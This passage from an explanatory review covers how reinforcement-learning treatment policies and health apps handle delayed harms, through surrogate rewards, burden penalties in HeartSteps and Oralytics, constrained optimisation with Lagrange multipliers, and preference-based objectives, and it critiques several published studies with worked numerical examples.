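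### When a policy trains on the prediction

Athey and colleagues give an example of how the index can go wrong with a new treatment. A company finds that people who click on its informative advertisements often buy the product, so it builds an index from clicks. It then tries clickbait, which raises clicks but not purchases, so the index predicts purchases that don't happen. Adding time spent on the website to the index reduces the error, because clickbait affects time spent less than it affects clicks.

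A reinforcement-learning system rewarded for improving an early measurement would favor treatments that improve it even if they don't reduce the late harm. In the dialysis example, it could give a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys produce more urine whether or not they are recovering. If this cut the share of patients with low urine output from 30% to 5%, the predicted risk of dialysis would fall by 2.5 percentage points. The policy would choose the drug even if dehydration raised the actual risk by 1 point. This is the surrogate paradox again, but here training actively searches for treatments that cause it.

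Even random errors become a problem when a policy can choose among many treatments. Suppose 25 treatments are equally good, and the prediction for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The treatment with the best prediction will look, on average, about 2 points better than it is. A trial of one treatment chosen in advance doesn't have this bias.

Comparability is also harder to defend. In older records, a patient whose creatinine had risen slightly by day 3 may have done well because doctors then stopped the drug responsible. Under a policy that continues the drug, the same reading could come before kidney failure. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) notes more generally that most surrogate methods estimate the effect of a single intervention, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy keeps acting after the early measurements.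 It found very little earlier work on new treatments within such a policy.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) came close to rewarding a surrogate index in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. They used 21,189 intensive-care stays to train a model that predicts a patient's risk of death from current measurements. They gave a reward whenever the predicted risk fell over a four-hour period, in addition to +1 for discharge and −1 for death. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 85% of the time. At the threshold they examined, though, only 34% of the patients it flagged died.

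With this extra reward, the system's average fluid recommendation fell from 485 to 419 ml per four hours, and it rejected 64.0% of doctors' decisions, down from 69.9%. Liu and colleagues consider the new recommendations closer to doctors' short-term goals, but it's impossible to tell from the records whether they would save more lives.

By Ng's theorem, a reward for changes in predicted risk should not alter the best policy if there is no discounting and the potential, here based on predicted risk, returns to zero at the end. But Liu and colleagues applied this reward only to steps that did not end in discharge or death. The total reward therefore still includes the last predicted risk, and a policy gets extra credit for lowering it. This may explain part of the change in recommendations, along with ordinary estimation error.

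Recent methods relax the assumptions in different ways:

- *Impatient Bandits* (2025) uses early signals as imperfect evidence about the delayed reward instead of replacing it. The setting is online recommendations, where the real outcome eventually arrives and can correct the early signals.
- *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses cases where an unrecorded factor distorts the index. Frailty, for example, could affect both a patient's early readings and their survival.
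- *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) describes an alternative that does not need one early measurement to carry the whole effect. It uses a short experiment to learn how people move from state to state, then projects those movements forward.

The projection in the last of these assumes that the movements follow the same rules later as during the experiment. If a drug starts an injury that no early measurement detects, the projection will omit it. The imperfect signals in *Impatient Bandits* are safer in this respect only if someone keeps recording the late outcome.

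Technology companies can also use an index based on experiments, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, distinguishes from one based on observation. An observational index relies on the link between early and late results across individual people. An experimental index uses many past trials to check whether the treatments that improved the early measurement also improved the late outcome. The experimental index is a much better check on clickbait and diuretics, but it needs many trials with long follow-up. For blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, two of those trials would be ACCORD and ADVANCE, and their results conflict.

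## How have health apps charged for harm that builds up over weeks?

A phone app that suggests a walk can measure whether the suggestion worked by counting the user's steps over the next half hour. But if it sends suggestions all day, the user gets used to them, stops reading them and may eventually delete the app. Researchers call this *user burden*. This delayed harm is far milder than losing a finger, but it is easier to study because it is common and the app makes hundreds of decisions per user about whether to send a suggestion.

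Most of these apps learn with a *contextual bandit*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that chooses the action with the best expected immediate reward in the current situation. A bandit ignores how today's action affects tomorrow's situation. A prompt rarely makes anyone walk less in the next half hour, so a bandit tends to send too many. An algorithm that planned over the whole study could avoid this, but it would need more data than one person can supply. The designs below keep most of the bandit's simplicity and add a penalty for the burden of repeated prompts.

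### How a small charge changes the decision

Suppose an app decides twice a day, for 70 days, whether to remind someone to brush their teeth. A reminder adds 10 seconds of brushing if the person did not get one last time, and only 2 seconds if they did. A bandit always sends, because 10 and 2 are both more than zero. Now subtract a small charge from the reward for every reminder:

| Charge per reminder | What the app does | Reminders sent | Extra brushing over 70 days |
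| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Sends every time | 140 | 288 seconds |
| 3 seconds | Sends every other time | 70 | 700 seconds |
| 12 seconds | Never sends | 0 | 0 seconds |

The 3-second penalty more than doubles the extra brushing while halving the number of reminders. The last column excludes the penalty, which is used only to guide learning.

The correct charge here works out to 5 seconds per reminder. The best rule gains 10 seconds every two decisions, an average of 5 per decision, and each reminder delays the next useful one by one decision. But any charge between 2 and 10 seconds leads to the same choices, so the designer doesn't need to know the exact figure.

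### HeartSteps: estimating the delayed cost

In the first study of HeartSteps, the physical-activity app, 37 inactive adults each had a 30% chance of getting a suggestion at each of five times a day for 42 days. After a run of suggestions, a new one had less effect, and later activity was lower too. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) used these data to design an algorithm for a 90-day trial in people with raised blood pressure. The reward was the logarithm of the step count in the half hour after each decision.

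The algorithm keeps a running *dosage* for each user:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \mathbf{1}[\text{a suggestion was sent since the last decision}]$$

Each suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves in just under three days. The dosage approaches 20 for a user who gets a suggestion before every decision.

Every night the algorithm estimates the delayed cost of sending another suggestion at each dosage $x$:

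$$\eta(x) = \gamma\,\big[H(x, 0) - H(x, 1)\big]$$

$H(x,1)$ is the expected discounted reward from the next decision onwards if the app sends a suggestion now, and $H(x,0)$ is the same quantity if it doesn't. To limit noise, Liao and colleagues calculate $H$ from a simplified model in which a suggestion affects the future only by raising the dosage. They blend the result with an estimate from the first study.

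The app then sends a suggestion with probability

$$P\big(f(s)^\top \beta > \eta(x)\big)$$

where $f(s)^\top\beta$ is the immediate benefit in the current situation $s$. The algorithm is uncertain about $\beta$, so this is the probability that the benefit exceeds the delayed cost. Setting $\eta$ to zero turns the method back into a bandit. The designers also kept the probability between 10% and 80%, so that the app would go on learning and researchers could analyse the data afterwards.

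In simulations based on the first study, the new algorithm earned more total reward than an ordinary bandit for 29 of 37 participants. The average gain was about 30 points over 450 decisions, or roughly 7% more steps per half hour if the reward is the natural logarithm of the step count. The gain can't all be attributed to the delayed-cost term, because the new algorithm also modelled ordinary activity more robustly. The test also favoured the new algorithm, because fatigue in the simulator followed the same dosage formula that the algorithm used.

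A discount factor of 0.9 for the delayed cost worked best in the simulations. With five decisions a day, a loss one week away keeps only 2.5% of its weight, so the algorithm mainly accounts for fatigue over the next few days. A higher value would have covered more of the 90 days but made the estimates noisier.

A pilot with eight people exposed two weaknesses in the algorithm. One user responded strongly at first and began to lose interest around 10 July, but the app kept sending suggestions at nearly the same rate until about 16 July. Another never responded at all, yet the app sent suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40%. Liao and colleagues began revising the algorithm to address both problems. Seven of the eight users averaged more steps than in their first week, when the app sent nothing, but the pilot had no control group.

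### Oralytics: a charge written by hand

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, decides before each morning and evening brushing whether to send a message. An electric toothbrush measures the result. The score for a session is

$$Q = \min(B - P,\ 180)$$

where $B$ is the number of seconds spent brushing and $P$ is the number spent pressing too hard. The cap keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long.

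Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, trained the algorithm on a *surrogate reward*, $R = Q - C$, but judged it on total $Q$. The cost $C$ is zero when the app sends nothing. When it sends a message,

$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbf{1}[\bar{B} > 111]\,\mathbf{1}[\bar{A} > 0.5] + \xi_2\,\mathbf{1}[\bar{A} > 0.8]$$

Here $\bar{B}$ is the user's average brushing score over the past week and $\bar{A}$ is the share of decisions in that week at which the app sent a message, both weighted towards recent days. The first penalty applies to people who already brush well and have been sent messages about half the time, and the second applies to anyone who has been sent them about 80% of the time. Someone with no recent messages who is then sent one at every decision would pass the first threshold after six messages and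 the second after ten, which takes five days.

The 2022 plan set both $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ to 100. In practice, the penalty discourages messages gradually, because the algorithm models the benefit of a message as a linear function of recent messages and brushing and can only approximate a sudden jump in the penalty with a slope. If it could represent the jump exactly, hardly any message would be worth sending once a penalty applied, since two minutes of good brushing earns 120 points.

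Trella and colleagues considered an algorithm that would learn how each message changes the user's later states. They rejected it because each person would provide only 140 noisy decisions, too few to estimate the extra parameters. It might also have been less stable, and the team couldn't easily change it once the trial had begun. The hand-written penalty $C$ plays the same role as $\eta$ in HeartSteps, but the algorithm doesn't have to learn its size. The bandit favours a message only if the expected gain in brushing exceeds $C$.

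The team chose the weights $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ by simulation. They modelled brushing on 13 people from an earlier study, which had sent no messages, so they had to assume how people would respond to them. When a simulated user got too many messages, the effect of later ones fell to 80%, 50% or 0% of its original size, depending on the scenario. If messages then became less frequent, the user recovered fully after a week. The team tried a grid of values for the two weights, running 100 simulated trials of 72 users for each. Having no penalty gave the worst results in every scenario, both for the average user and for users at the 25th percentile. Higher penalties worked better in scenarios where messages lost more of their effect.

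This result supports the penalty less than it seems to, because simulated users became tired under exactly the conditions that triggered the penalty. The simulation shows that the penalty helps if the designers are right about when people tire of messages, but it can't show whether they are right. Also, none of the simulated users deleted the app.

### The Oralytics trial

The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, after a 10-person pilot described in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79 people enrolled for 70 days each and that a software fault spoiled the data from seven of them. The algorithm pooled everyone's data and updated its policy weekly. Its reward still combined brushing quality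 with an approximation of a message's later effects.

The trial showed that a learning algorithm with a penalty for burden can run largely unattended in a registered clinical trial. It could not show whether the penalty reduced burden, because every participant had the same algorithm, which included the penalty. The team planned a randomised second phase for spring 2025.

The way the app updated its message schedule could also have added to the burden. Each morning the system drew up a new schedule for every participant, and the phone downloaded it when the participant opened the app. If they didn't open it, the phone kept following the previous schedule. This protected the trial from network failures, but people who had stopped opening the app, perhaps because they were tired of it, got messages based on older information about them.

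Sending messages at better times might reduce the number that annoy people for no benefit. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) compares timing strategies by how well they match when people brush their teeth. Its simulations let the messages alter later brushing times, and the researchers used the results to choose a strategy for an ongoing trial.

### Separating benefit from burden

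A more recent design deals with an outcome that takes longer to appear. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm for ADAPT, a 36-week trial in cardiac rehabilitation patients that was due to start in autumn 2026. The algorithm decides 12 times a week whether to suggest activity. The outcome is the score, from 1 to 7, on a weekly questionnaire about how being active feels, because people who enjoy exercise are more likely to keep doing it.

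The design starts from a causal diagram, in which experts draw arrows from causes to effects. A suggestion can help by getting the patient to walk more and to expect to enjoy walking, which raises the next weekly score. It can also hurt by making the patient less engaged with the app. The patient then finds the app less useful the following week, responds to it less, and has a lower score the week after that. The harm therefore takes a week longer than the benefit to affect the score.

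The algorithm estimates how useful the patient finds the app ($\hat{e}_w$) mostly from behaviour, such as completing daily check-ins, viewing pages and wearing the activity tracker. Patients also rate the app's usefulness directly, but those ratings got a weight of zero because they added nothing to the behavioural data.

Liu and colleagues tested three changes to a basic reward, which was the estimated weekly score $\hat{b}_{w+1}$:

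- *A weekly value function* estimates future reward from a short summary of the patient at the end of each week.
- *Potential-based shaping* adds the change in perceived usefulness, so that the reward becomes $\hat{b}_{w+1} + \gamma\,\hat{e}_{w+1} - \hat{e}_w$.
- *Reward redistribution*, which they added on top of shaping, divides the weekly reward among the 12 decisions using what happened after each one.

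The shaping term makes the reward reflect irritation with the app sooner, but it doesn't change which policy is best, so irritation matters in the long run only if it also lowers the weekly scores.

To compare the rewards, the researchers built models of 28 patients from an earlier 12-week trial. They ran 200 simulated trials, each with 75 patients drawn from those models and followed for 36 weeks. They also made one version of the simulator with a stronger burden and another with a stronger benefit.

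Neither the basic algorithm nor shaping alone did better than sending suggestions at random half the time, and the weekly value function didn't help either. Only shaping combined with redistribution beat random sending. The margin was small in the original simulator and the high-burden version, and clear in the high-benefit version. A weekly discount factor of 0.9 worked better than 0.5, which gives little weight to anything more than two weeks ahead.

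The successful version changed the timing of suggestions more than their number. In the original and high-benefit simulators, it raised the average chance of a morning suggestion to about 53% and lowered the afternoon chance to about 47%, so the total stayed almost the same. In the high-burden simulator, where sending fewer suggestions might have been useful, it barely changed either chance. Liu and colleagues didn't test redistribution without shaping, so it is unclear whether the information about burden helped.

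The choice of patients may also have made burden look milder than it is. The models used data only from people who had completed the earlier trial, and the researchers excluded eight of those 43 for providing too little tracker or survey data and another seven because their scores were already close to the maximum. A burden penalty is meant to protect people who quit because the app annoyed them or who stopped wearing the tracker, but the simulator contains few or none of them.

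### What could hospitals borrow?

The running dosage is the easiest part to reuse. Including a running total of vasopressor doses in the recorded state would help an algorithm attribute a late injury to the right treatment. The designer could also add a penalty that rises with the total, as the risk to the fingers does.

It would be much harder to learn how large the penalty should be. HeartSteps could estimate the effect of fatigue because it randomised when people got suggestions, and because the same person became tired and recovered many times. In hospital records, sicker patients get higher doses, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the dose from that of the illness. Losing a finger is also permanent, so it can't be observed repeatedly in the same patient the way fatigue can. Limb injury is rare too. If a new dosing policy doubled its rate from 0.25% to 0.5%, a randomised trial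 would need about 9,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

The apps also experiment in ways that a hospital could not. HeartSteps withheld a suggestion at least 20% of the time, even when the algorithm estimated a high probability that it would help, but withholding vasopressors from a fifth of patients in shock would be indefensible.

A hospital would therefore have to write the penalty by hand, as the Oralytics team did, using whatever trials and case records exist. Mistakes would be more serious than in the toothbrushing app, where too large a penalty means someone misses a few reminders. If a dosing system penalizes vasopressors too heavily, a patient may die of low blood pressure. If it reacts too slowly, the damage may be permanent. HeartSteps took about six days to respond to a user who was losing interest, whereas gangrene typically appeared within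 one to four days in the cases described earlier.

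## Should a later harm be a price or a limit, and who sets the figure?

A hospital that doesn't want its dosing system to cause patients to lose their hands can give the training algorithm one of two figures. The designer can set a price, called a *weighted penalty*, by choosing how many points to subtract for each injury. The number of injuries then depends on the size of the penalty. Alternatively, the designer can set a limit on how many injuries are acceptable, called a *constraint*, and training finds the penalty that keeps the policy within it.

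### How training turns a limit into a price

The standard framework for limits is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each step has a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$. The cost might be 1 when a patient loses a hand and 0 otherwise. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a compact definition. The best policy $\pi$ is the one that solves

$$\max_\pi\ E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \kappa$$

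where $\kappa$ is the limit and both sums run over the whole episode.

Write $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ for the two expected totals. The *Lagrangian* combines them into one objective:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big[C(\pi) - \kappa\big], \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

We can think of the *multiplier* $\lambda$ as chosen by an opponent who wants to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can lower $L$ without bound. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $L = R(\pi)$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the limit.

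For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\kappa$ is a constant, so the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. The multiplier is a price per unit of harm. Training raises it when there is too much harm and lowers it when there is less than the limit allows:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,[C - \kappa]\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* updates its multiplier after each batch of simulated treatment, with a limit on the average cost per decision.

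In an invented example, a drug saves lives but causes some patients to lose a hand, and the hospital will accept 40 lost hands among 4,000 patients.

| Group (1,000 patients each) | Lives saved by the drug | Hands lost | Lives saved per hand lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 15 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 25 | 0.2 |

The policy treats a group if the lives saved per hand lost exceed the current price. Start the price at zero and let $\alpha$ be 0.03:

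| Round | Price (lives per hand) | Groups treated | Hands lost | Change in price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | A, B, C, D | 70 | +0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | A, B, C | 45 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 1.05 | A, B | 25 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.60 | A, B, C | 45 | +0.15 |
| 5 | 0.75 | A, B, C | 45 | +0.15 |
| 6 | 0.90 | A, B, C | 45 | +0.15 |

Rounds 3 to 6 then repeat forever, with an average of exactly 40 lost hands. The best policy within the limit treats groups A and B and a random three quarters of group C, saving 175 lives. A penalty just below 1 leads to 45 lost hands and one just above 1 leads to 25, so no fixed penalty would reliably produce 40. Doctors might reasonably object to a policy that chooses at random which patients in group C to treat.

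Prices and limits also lead to different treatment decisions when the patients change. Suppose that at another hospital the drug saves as many lives but causes the loss of twice as many hands. With a fixed price of 0.75 lives per hand, the policy treats groups A and B, saving 160 lives while 50 hands are lost. With a limit of 40 hands, it treats group A and two thirds of group B, saving 140 lives. The limit prevents ten amputations, but 20 more patients die, a trade that nobody at the hospital chose. A limit makes more sense for something that can run out, such as dialysis machines.

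A simple inequality helps to check whether training has worked. Let policy 1 be the best at price $\lambda_1$, and policy 2 the best at a higher price $\lambda_2$. Each must score at least as well as the other at its own price, so

$$\lambda_1\,(C_1 - C_2)\ \le\ R_1 - R_2\ \le\ \lambda_2\,(C_1 - C_2)$$

With the best policy at each price, a higher price can therefore never lead to more harm, and the reward given up per unit of harm avoided must lie between the lower and higher prices. If the results break either rule, training missed the best policy or the researchers measured something other than what they trained on.

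Neither method solves the problem of delay. Some definitions discount the costs as well as the rewards. At the 0.4% weight calculated earlier for day 90, a policy that injured every patient on that day would satisfy a limit of one injury per 100 patients. The designer can avoid this by not discounting the costs.

The multiplier can also fall too early. If injuries appear months after treatment, the recorded harm is zero at first, and training lowers the multiplier while the damage is building up. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) studies a related failure in simulated content recommendation, where a penalty fades during a quiet period and the same harmful content then spreads as widely as before. In Hiremath's solution, the platform keeps a lasting record of where harm occurred and makes those areas harder to reach. On networks of 250 nodes, this cut the second outbreak's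 peak from 98% to 33% of the first outbreak's peak. A hospital can't reroute a disease like this, but it could stop the multiplier from falling until follow-up is complete.

### When the average hides a severe injury

A limit on average harm can permit severe harm to a few people. Suppose one drug gives every patient a day of nausea, a harm scored as 1. Another has no side effects in 99 patients out of 100 but destroys the kidneys of the hundredth, a harm scored as 100. The average harm is 1 for both, so any limit on the average allows both drugs or neither.

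*Conditional value at risk* is the average cost among the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of patients:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \Big\{ z + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(C - z,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

The best $z$ is the lowest cost in that group, and the second term adds the group's average excess over $z$. For the worst-off 5%, the result is 1 for the nausea drug and 20 for the kidney drug, so a limit of 5 would rule out the kidney drug.

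This helps only if injuries vary in severity. If the only possible harm is a lost hand, and fewer than 5% of patients suffer it, the worst-off 5% includes all the injured patients and some uninjured ones. The tail average is then 20 times the overall average, so limiting one is equivalent to limiting the other. The measure also counts harms that the policy didn't cause. In intensive care, most of the worst-off 5% would probably have died under any policy.

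In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) instead ask whether a patient did worse than they would have on a reference treatment. In their invented example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Giving everyone surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of those decisions leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only for the first choice lowers the total to 29 and the share of harmful decisions to a quarter.

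For a patient in state $x$, the *harm rate* of treatment $a$ compared with reference treatment $a'$ is

$$HR(x; a, a') = P\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\big)$$

where $Y(a)$ is the outcome the patient would have under $a$. Training then maximises the outcome minus $\beta$ times the harm rate. Li and colleagues also prove that any such penalty gives the same policy as some limit on total harm.

The difficulty is that nobody sees the same patient under both treatments. Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation $\rho$ between the two outcomes, which the data cannot reveal. With normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

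$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,a') - r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the average outcome, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\Phi$ the normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose a new drug is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2. If $\rho$ is 0, the drug harms 36% of patients. If $\rho$ is 0.5, it harms 31%, and as $\rho$ approaches 1, it harms almost nobody. The same trial data would fit all three.

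Li and colleagues tested the method on monthly HIV records for 8,916 synthetic patients over five years, with four drug combinations. These are the estimates for $\rho$ = 0.5:

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| No harm penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| β = 3 | 5.317 | 0.126 |
| β = 5 | 5.085 | 0.109 |
| β = 7 | 4.901 | 0.065 |

The smallest penalty cuts the harm rate by about half and the outcome by 12%. But the results fail the check above. Raising β from 3 to 5 should lower the outcome by 3 to 5 units for each unit of harm avoided, but these estimates imply about 14. Training discounted later months and these averages don't, which may explain part of the mismatch. The harm rate without a penalty is also 0.268 at all three values of $\rho$ that Li and colleagues tried, although the formula would normally make it change with $\rho$.

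A more basic limitation for delayed harm is that the method compares outcomes in the same month, so slow kidney damage wouldn't count until it affected the monthly outcome. The reference combination also has a harm rate of zero by definition, however badly patients do on it.

### Attempts on sepsis records

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, retrained the AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis system, with penalties for four hazards chosen by experts:

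| Hazard | Times the situation arose | Doctors' decisions that were unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, but no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

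They used trial and error to set the penalty at 30 points per unsafe decision. On the original scale of +100 for survival and −100 for death, one unsafe decision therefore counts as much as a rise of 15 percentage points in the risk of death. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, so even this large penalty reduced unsafe recommendations by only about 6%.

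Penalising decisions means that training doesn't have to wait for the injury, but the list of hazards has to be right. Two of the four hazards are failures to treat low blood pressure, and the retrained policy recommended low-dose vasopressors more often. None of the four concerns how long a patient stays on vasopressors, which is a risk factor for losing fingers. Some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions were probably deliberate, for example in dying patients or in people whose brain injury called for high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues didn't assess what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions.

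*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) used a limit instead. On average, at most 10% of treatments could break rules based on sepsis guidelines, for example by giving high-dose vasopressors before enough fluid. Doctors broke the rules 7.9% of the time. A policy trained without the limit broke them 18.2% of the time. Adding the limit lowered this to 7.8%, while the estimated value fell only from 0.591 to 0.582. With a richer description of the patient, the limit lowered violations from 13.1% to 5.3% and the estimated value from 0.679 to 0.662.

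Both constrained policies ended well below the 10% limit. If following the rules reduces reward, as these estimates suggest, the best policy would go right up to the limit, so the penalty set during training was probably too high. That may be harmless here, but a limit on vasopressor injuries enforced the same way could lead a policy to withhold drugs that patients needed.

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds limits based on the patient's condition. Oxygen saturation should stay at or above 92%, and urine output at or above 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour. It also adds a "guardian", a classifier that keeps the policy close to combinations of patient state and treatment found in the 18,923 recorded stays. The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA organ-failure score, so a fall from 2 to 1 earns eight times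 as much as a fall from 16 to 8.

The version with both safeguards had an estimated mortality of 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for the doctors. With the guardian alone, the estimate was 2.32%. With the limits alone, the policy almost never matched the doctors' decisions, and its score on a measure of abrupt changes in vasopressor dose was about 12 times theirs. Yan and colleagues could not estimate this policy's mortality. It still appeared to reduce unsafe oxygen and urine readings, because the model that predicted those readings had no reliable data on such unusual treatment.

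Their theory suggests allowing for errors in the model by training against a stricter limit than the one that matters. The margin covers mistakes in predicting the listed costs, but not an injury missing from the list. Oxygen and urine output are also surrogates, with the weaknesses described earlier.

### An antibiotic penalty that seemed to backfire

Antibiotic resistance is a delayed harm that falls mostly on other people. A strong antibiotic may cure one patient and leave resistant bacteria that infect the next. Lee and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, put a price on this. For each patient and day, the resistance penalty was

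$$\eta\,\big(\rho_i + 20\,\rho_p^2\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the resistant share of the patient's own bacteria, $\rho_p$ is the average share across the ward, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The rest of the reward covered killing bacteria, drug costs and failure to cure.

The simulation followed a ward of 200 patients for 30 days, and the policy chose among three invented drugs. In the main experiment, with $\eta$ = 0.4, the resistant share on the last day averaged 48.24%, compared with 62.63% under random prescribing. The policy also cured more of the infected patients (48.18% against 32.85%). It chose the "broad-spectrum" drug 57% of the time, compared with 34% under random prescribing. In this model, that drug is also the best at killing resistant bacteria, which makes the policy's preference for it less surprising.

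Random prescribing is a weak baseline, and the designers wrote much of the strategy into the reward. They added 15 points when a severely ill patient got the broad-spectrum drug and subtracted 80 when a mildly ill one did. With the weights used for half of the simulated prescribers, the bonus is worth 28.5 points. The resistance penalty on any day can't exceed about 15, even if every bacterium in the ward is resistant. The cure rate also misses relapses, because a patient counts as cured once the infection drops below a threshold.

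Lee and Liu then trained separate policies with $\eta$ set to 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5. The policy with the heaviest penalty had *more* resistance and fewer cures than the other two, although it still did better than random prescribing and two simple rules. It had almost stopped using the broad-spectrum drug. Lee and Liu suggest that resistance may have been higher because severely ill patients without an effective drug stay infectious for longer and spread resistant bacteria to others.

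This could explain why withholding the drug was a mistake, but not why the trained policy withheld it. By the inequality above, if training finds the best policy, a higher penalty on resistance should never lead to more resistance. A well-trained policy would have learned that untreated patients spread resistance, and would have treated them. One possible reason is that the penalty applies every day while the reported result is for day 30, so a policy could reduce resistance early and still end with more of it. Another is that training failed to find the best policy. Lee and Liu trained one policy per setting, so nobody knows whether a second run would give the same result. In either case, a designer who sees too much harm and keeps raising the penalty may make the harm worse.

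The simulated prescribers also disagreed about how much weight to give resistance. Half gave it a weight of 1.8, another 30% gave it 2.0, and the remaining 20% gave it only 0.2. The policy couldn't distinguish between these groups, so it learned a single compromise with an average weight of 1.54, which none of them used.

### Asking doctors and patients

Doctors can say which of two results they prefer instead of supplying a number. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to Parkinson's disease, with 13 outcomes including tremor, hallucinations, sleep and mood. A doctor sees two outcome profiles and the patient's age, sex and years with the disease, but not which drug produced which profile. A model learns from the answers how likely an average doctor is to prefer any profile to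 any other. The system recommends treatment if doctors would prefer a treated patient's result to a similar untreated patient's more than half the time. Because doctors' time is scarce, it shows them the pairs most likely to change its estimate of the treatment's effect. In tests built partly from real patient data, this led to better treatment choices than other ways of selecting pairs.

Giordani and colleagues contrast this with the *win ratio*, a method from clinical trials. It compares pairs of patients on the most important outcome first, and on the next only if they tie. If survival comes first and amputation second, any difference in survival outweighs any difference in amputations. Someone still has to judge the relative importance of the outcomes in advance.

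Counting preferences can hide severe harm too. Suppose a drug makes 60% of patients slightly better and catastrophically harms the other 40%. Doctors prefer the treated result nine times out of ten in the first group and never in the second. They therefore prefer it in 54% of all comparisons (0.6 × 0.9), so a rule based on counting preferences recommends the drug.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* scores each course of treatment from clinical narratives and trains a reward to rank the higher-scoring course first, instead of asking doctors directly for comparisons. Such a reward can reflect only the harms that someone had noticed when they wrote the narrative.

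Patients may want different trade-offs from their doctors, and from each other. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, estimate each patient's preference $H$ from a questionnaire and use it to weigh efficacy $F$ against toxicity $S$, with higher scores better for both:

$$U = \Phi(H)\,F + \big[1 - \Phi(H)\big]\,S$$

Suppose a strong drug scores 8 for efficacy and 3 for toxicity, and a mild one scores 5 and 7. A patient with $H$ = 0 weighs efficacy and toxicity equally and should get the mild drug (6.0 against 5.5). A patient with $H$ = 1 puts 84% of the weight on efficacy and should get the strong one (7.2 against 5.3).

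The questionnaire can be repeated at each stage of treatment, since preferences change. Zhong and Wang describe a student with epilepsy who would rather think clearly than be allowed to drive, but changes their mind after moving to the suburbs. Delayed harm makes it harder to account for such changes, because by the time the injury appears, the patient may no longer have the preferences that led them to accept the risk. Zhong and Wang have so far tested the method only in simulations, and a patient in septic shock usually can't fill in a questionnaire.

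### Quality-adjusted life years and the discount rate

Health economists often compare harms in *quality-adjusted life years*, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. Suppose a patient would live another 20 years at a quality of 0.9, or 0.7 after losing a hand. Losing the hand takes away 4 quality-adjusted years and dying takes away 18, so losing a hand is as bad as about 0.22 deaths. In the earlier example, the limit of 40 lost hands implied a price of about one life per hand, more than four times as high. At a price of 0.22, the policy would treat all of groups A, B and C, saving 180 lives and losing 45 hands.

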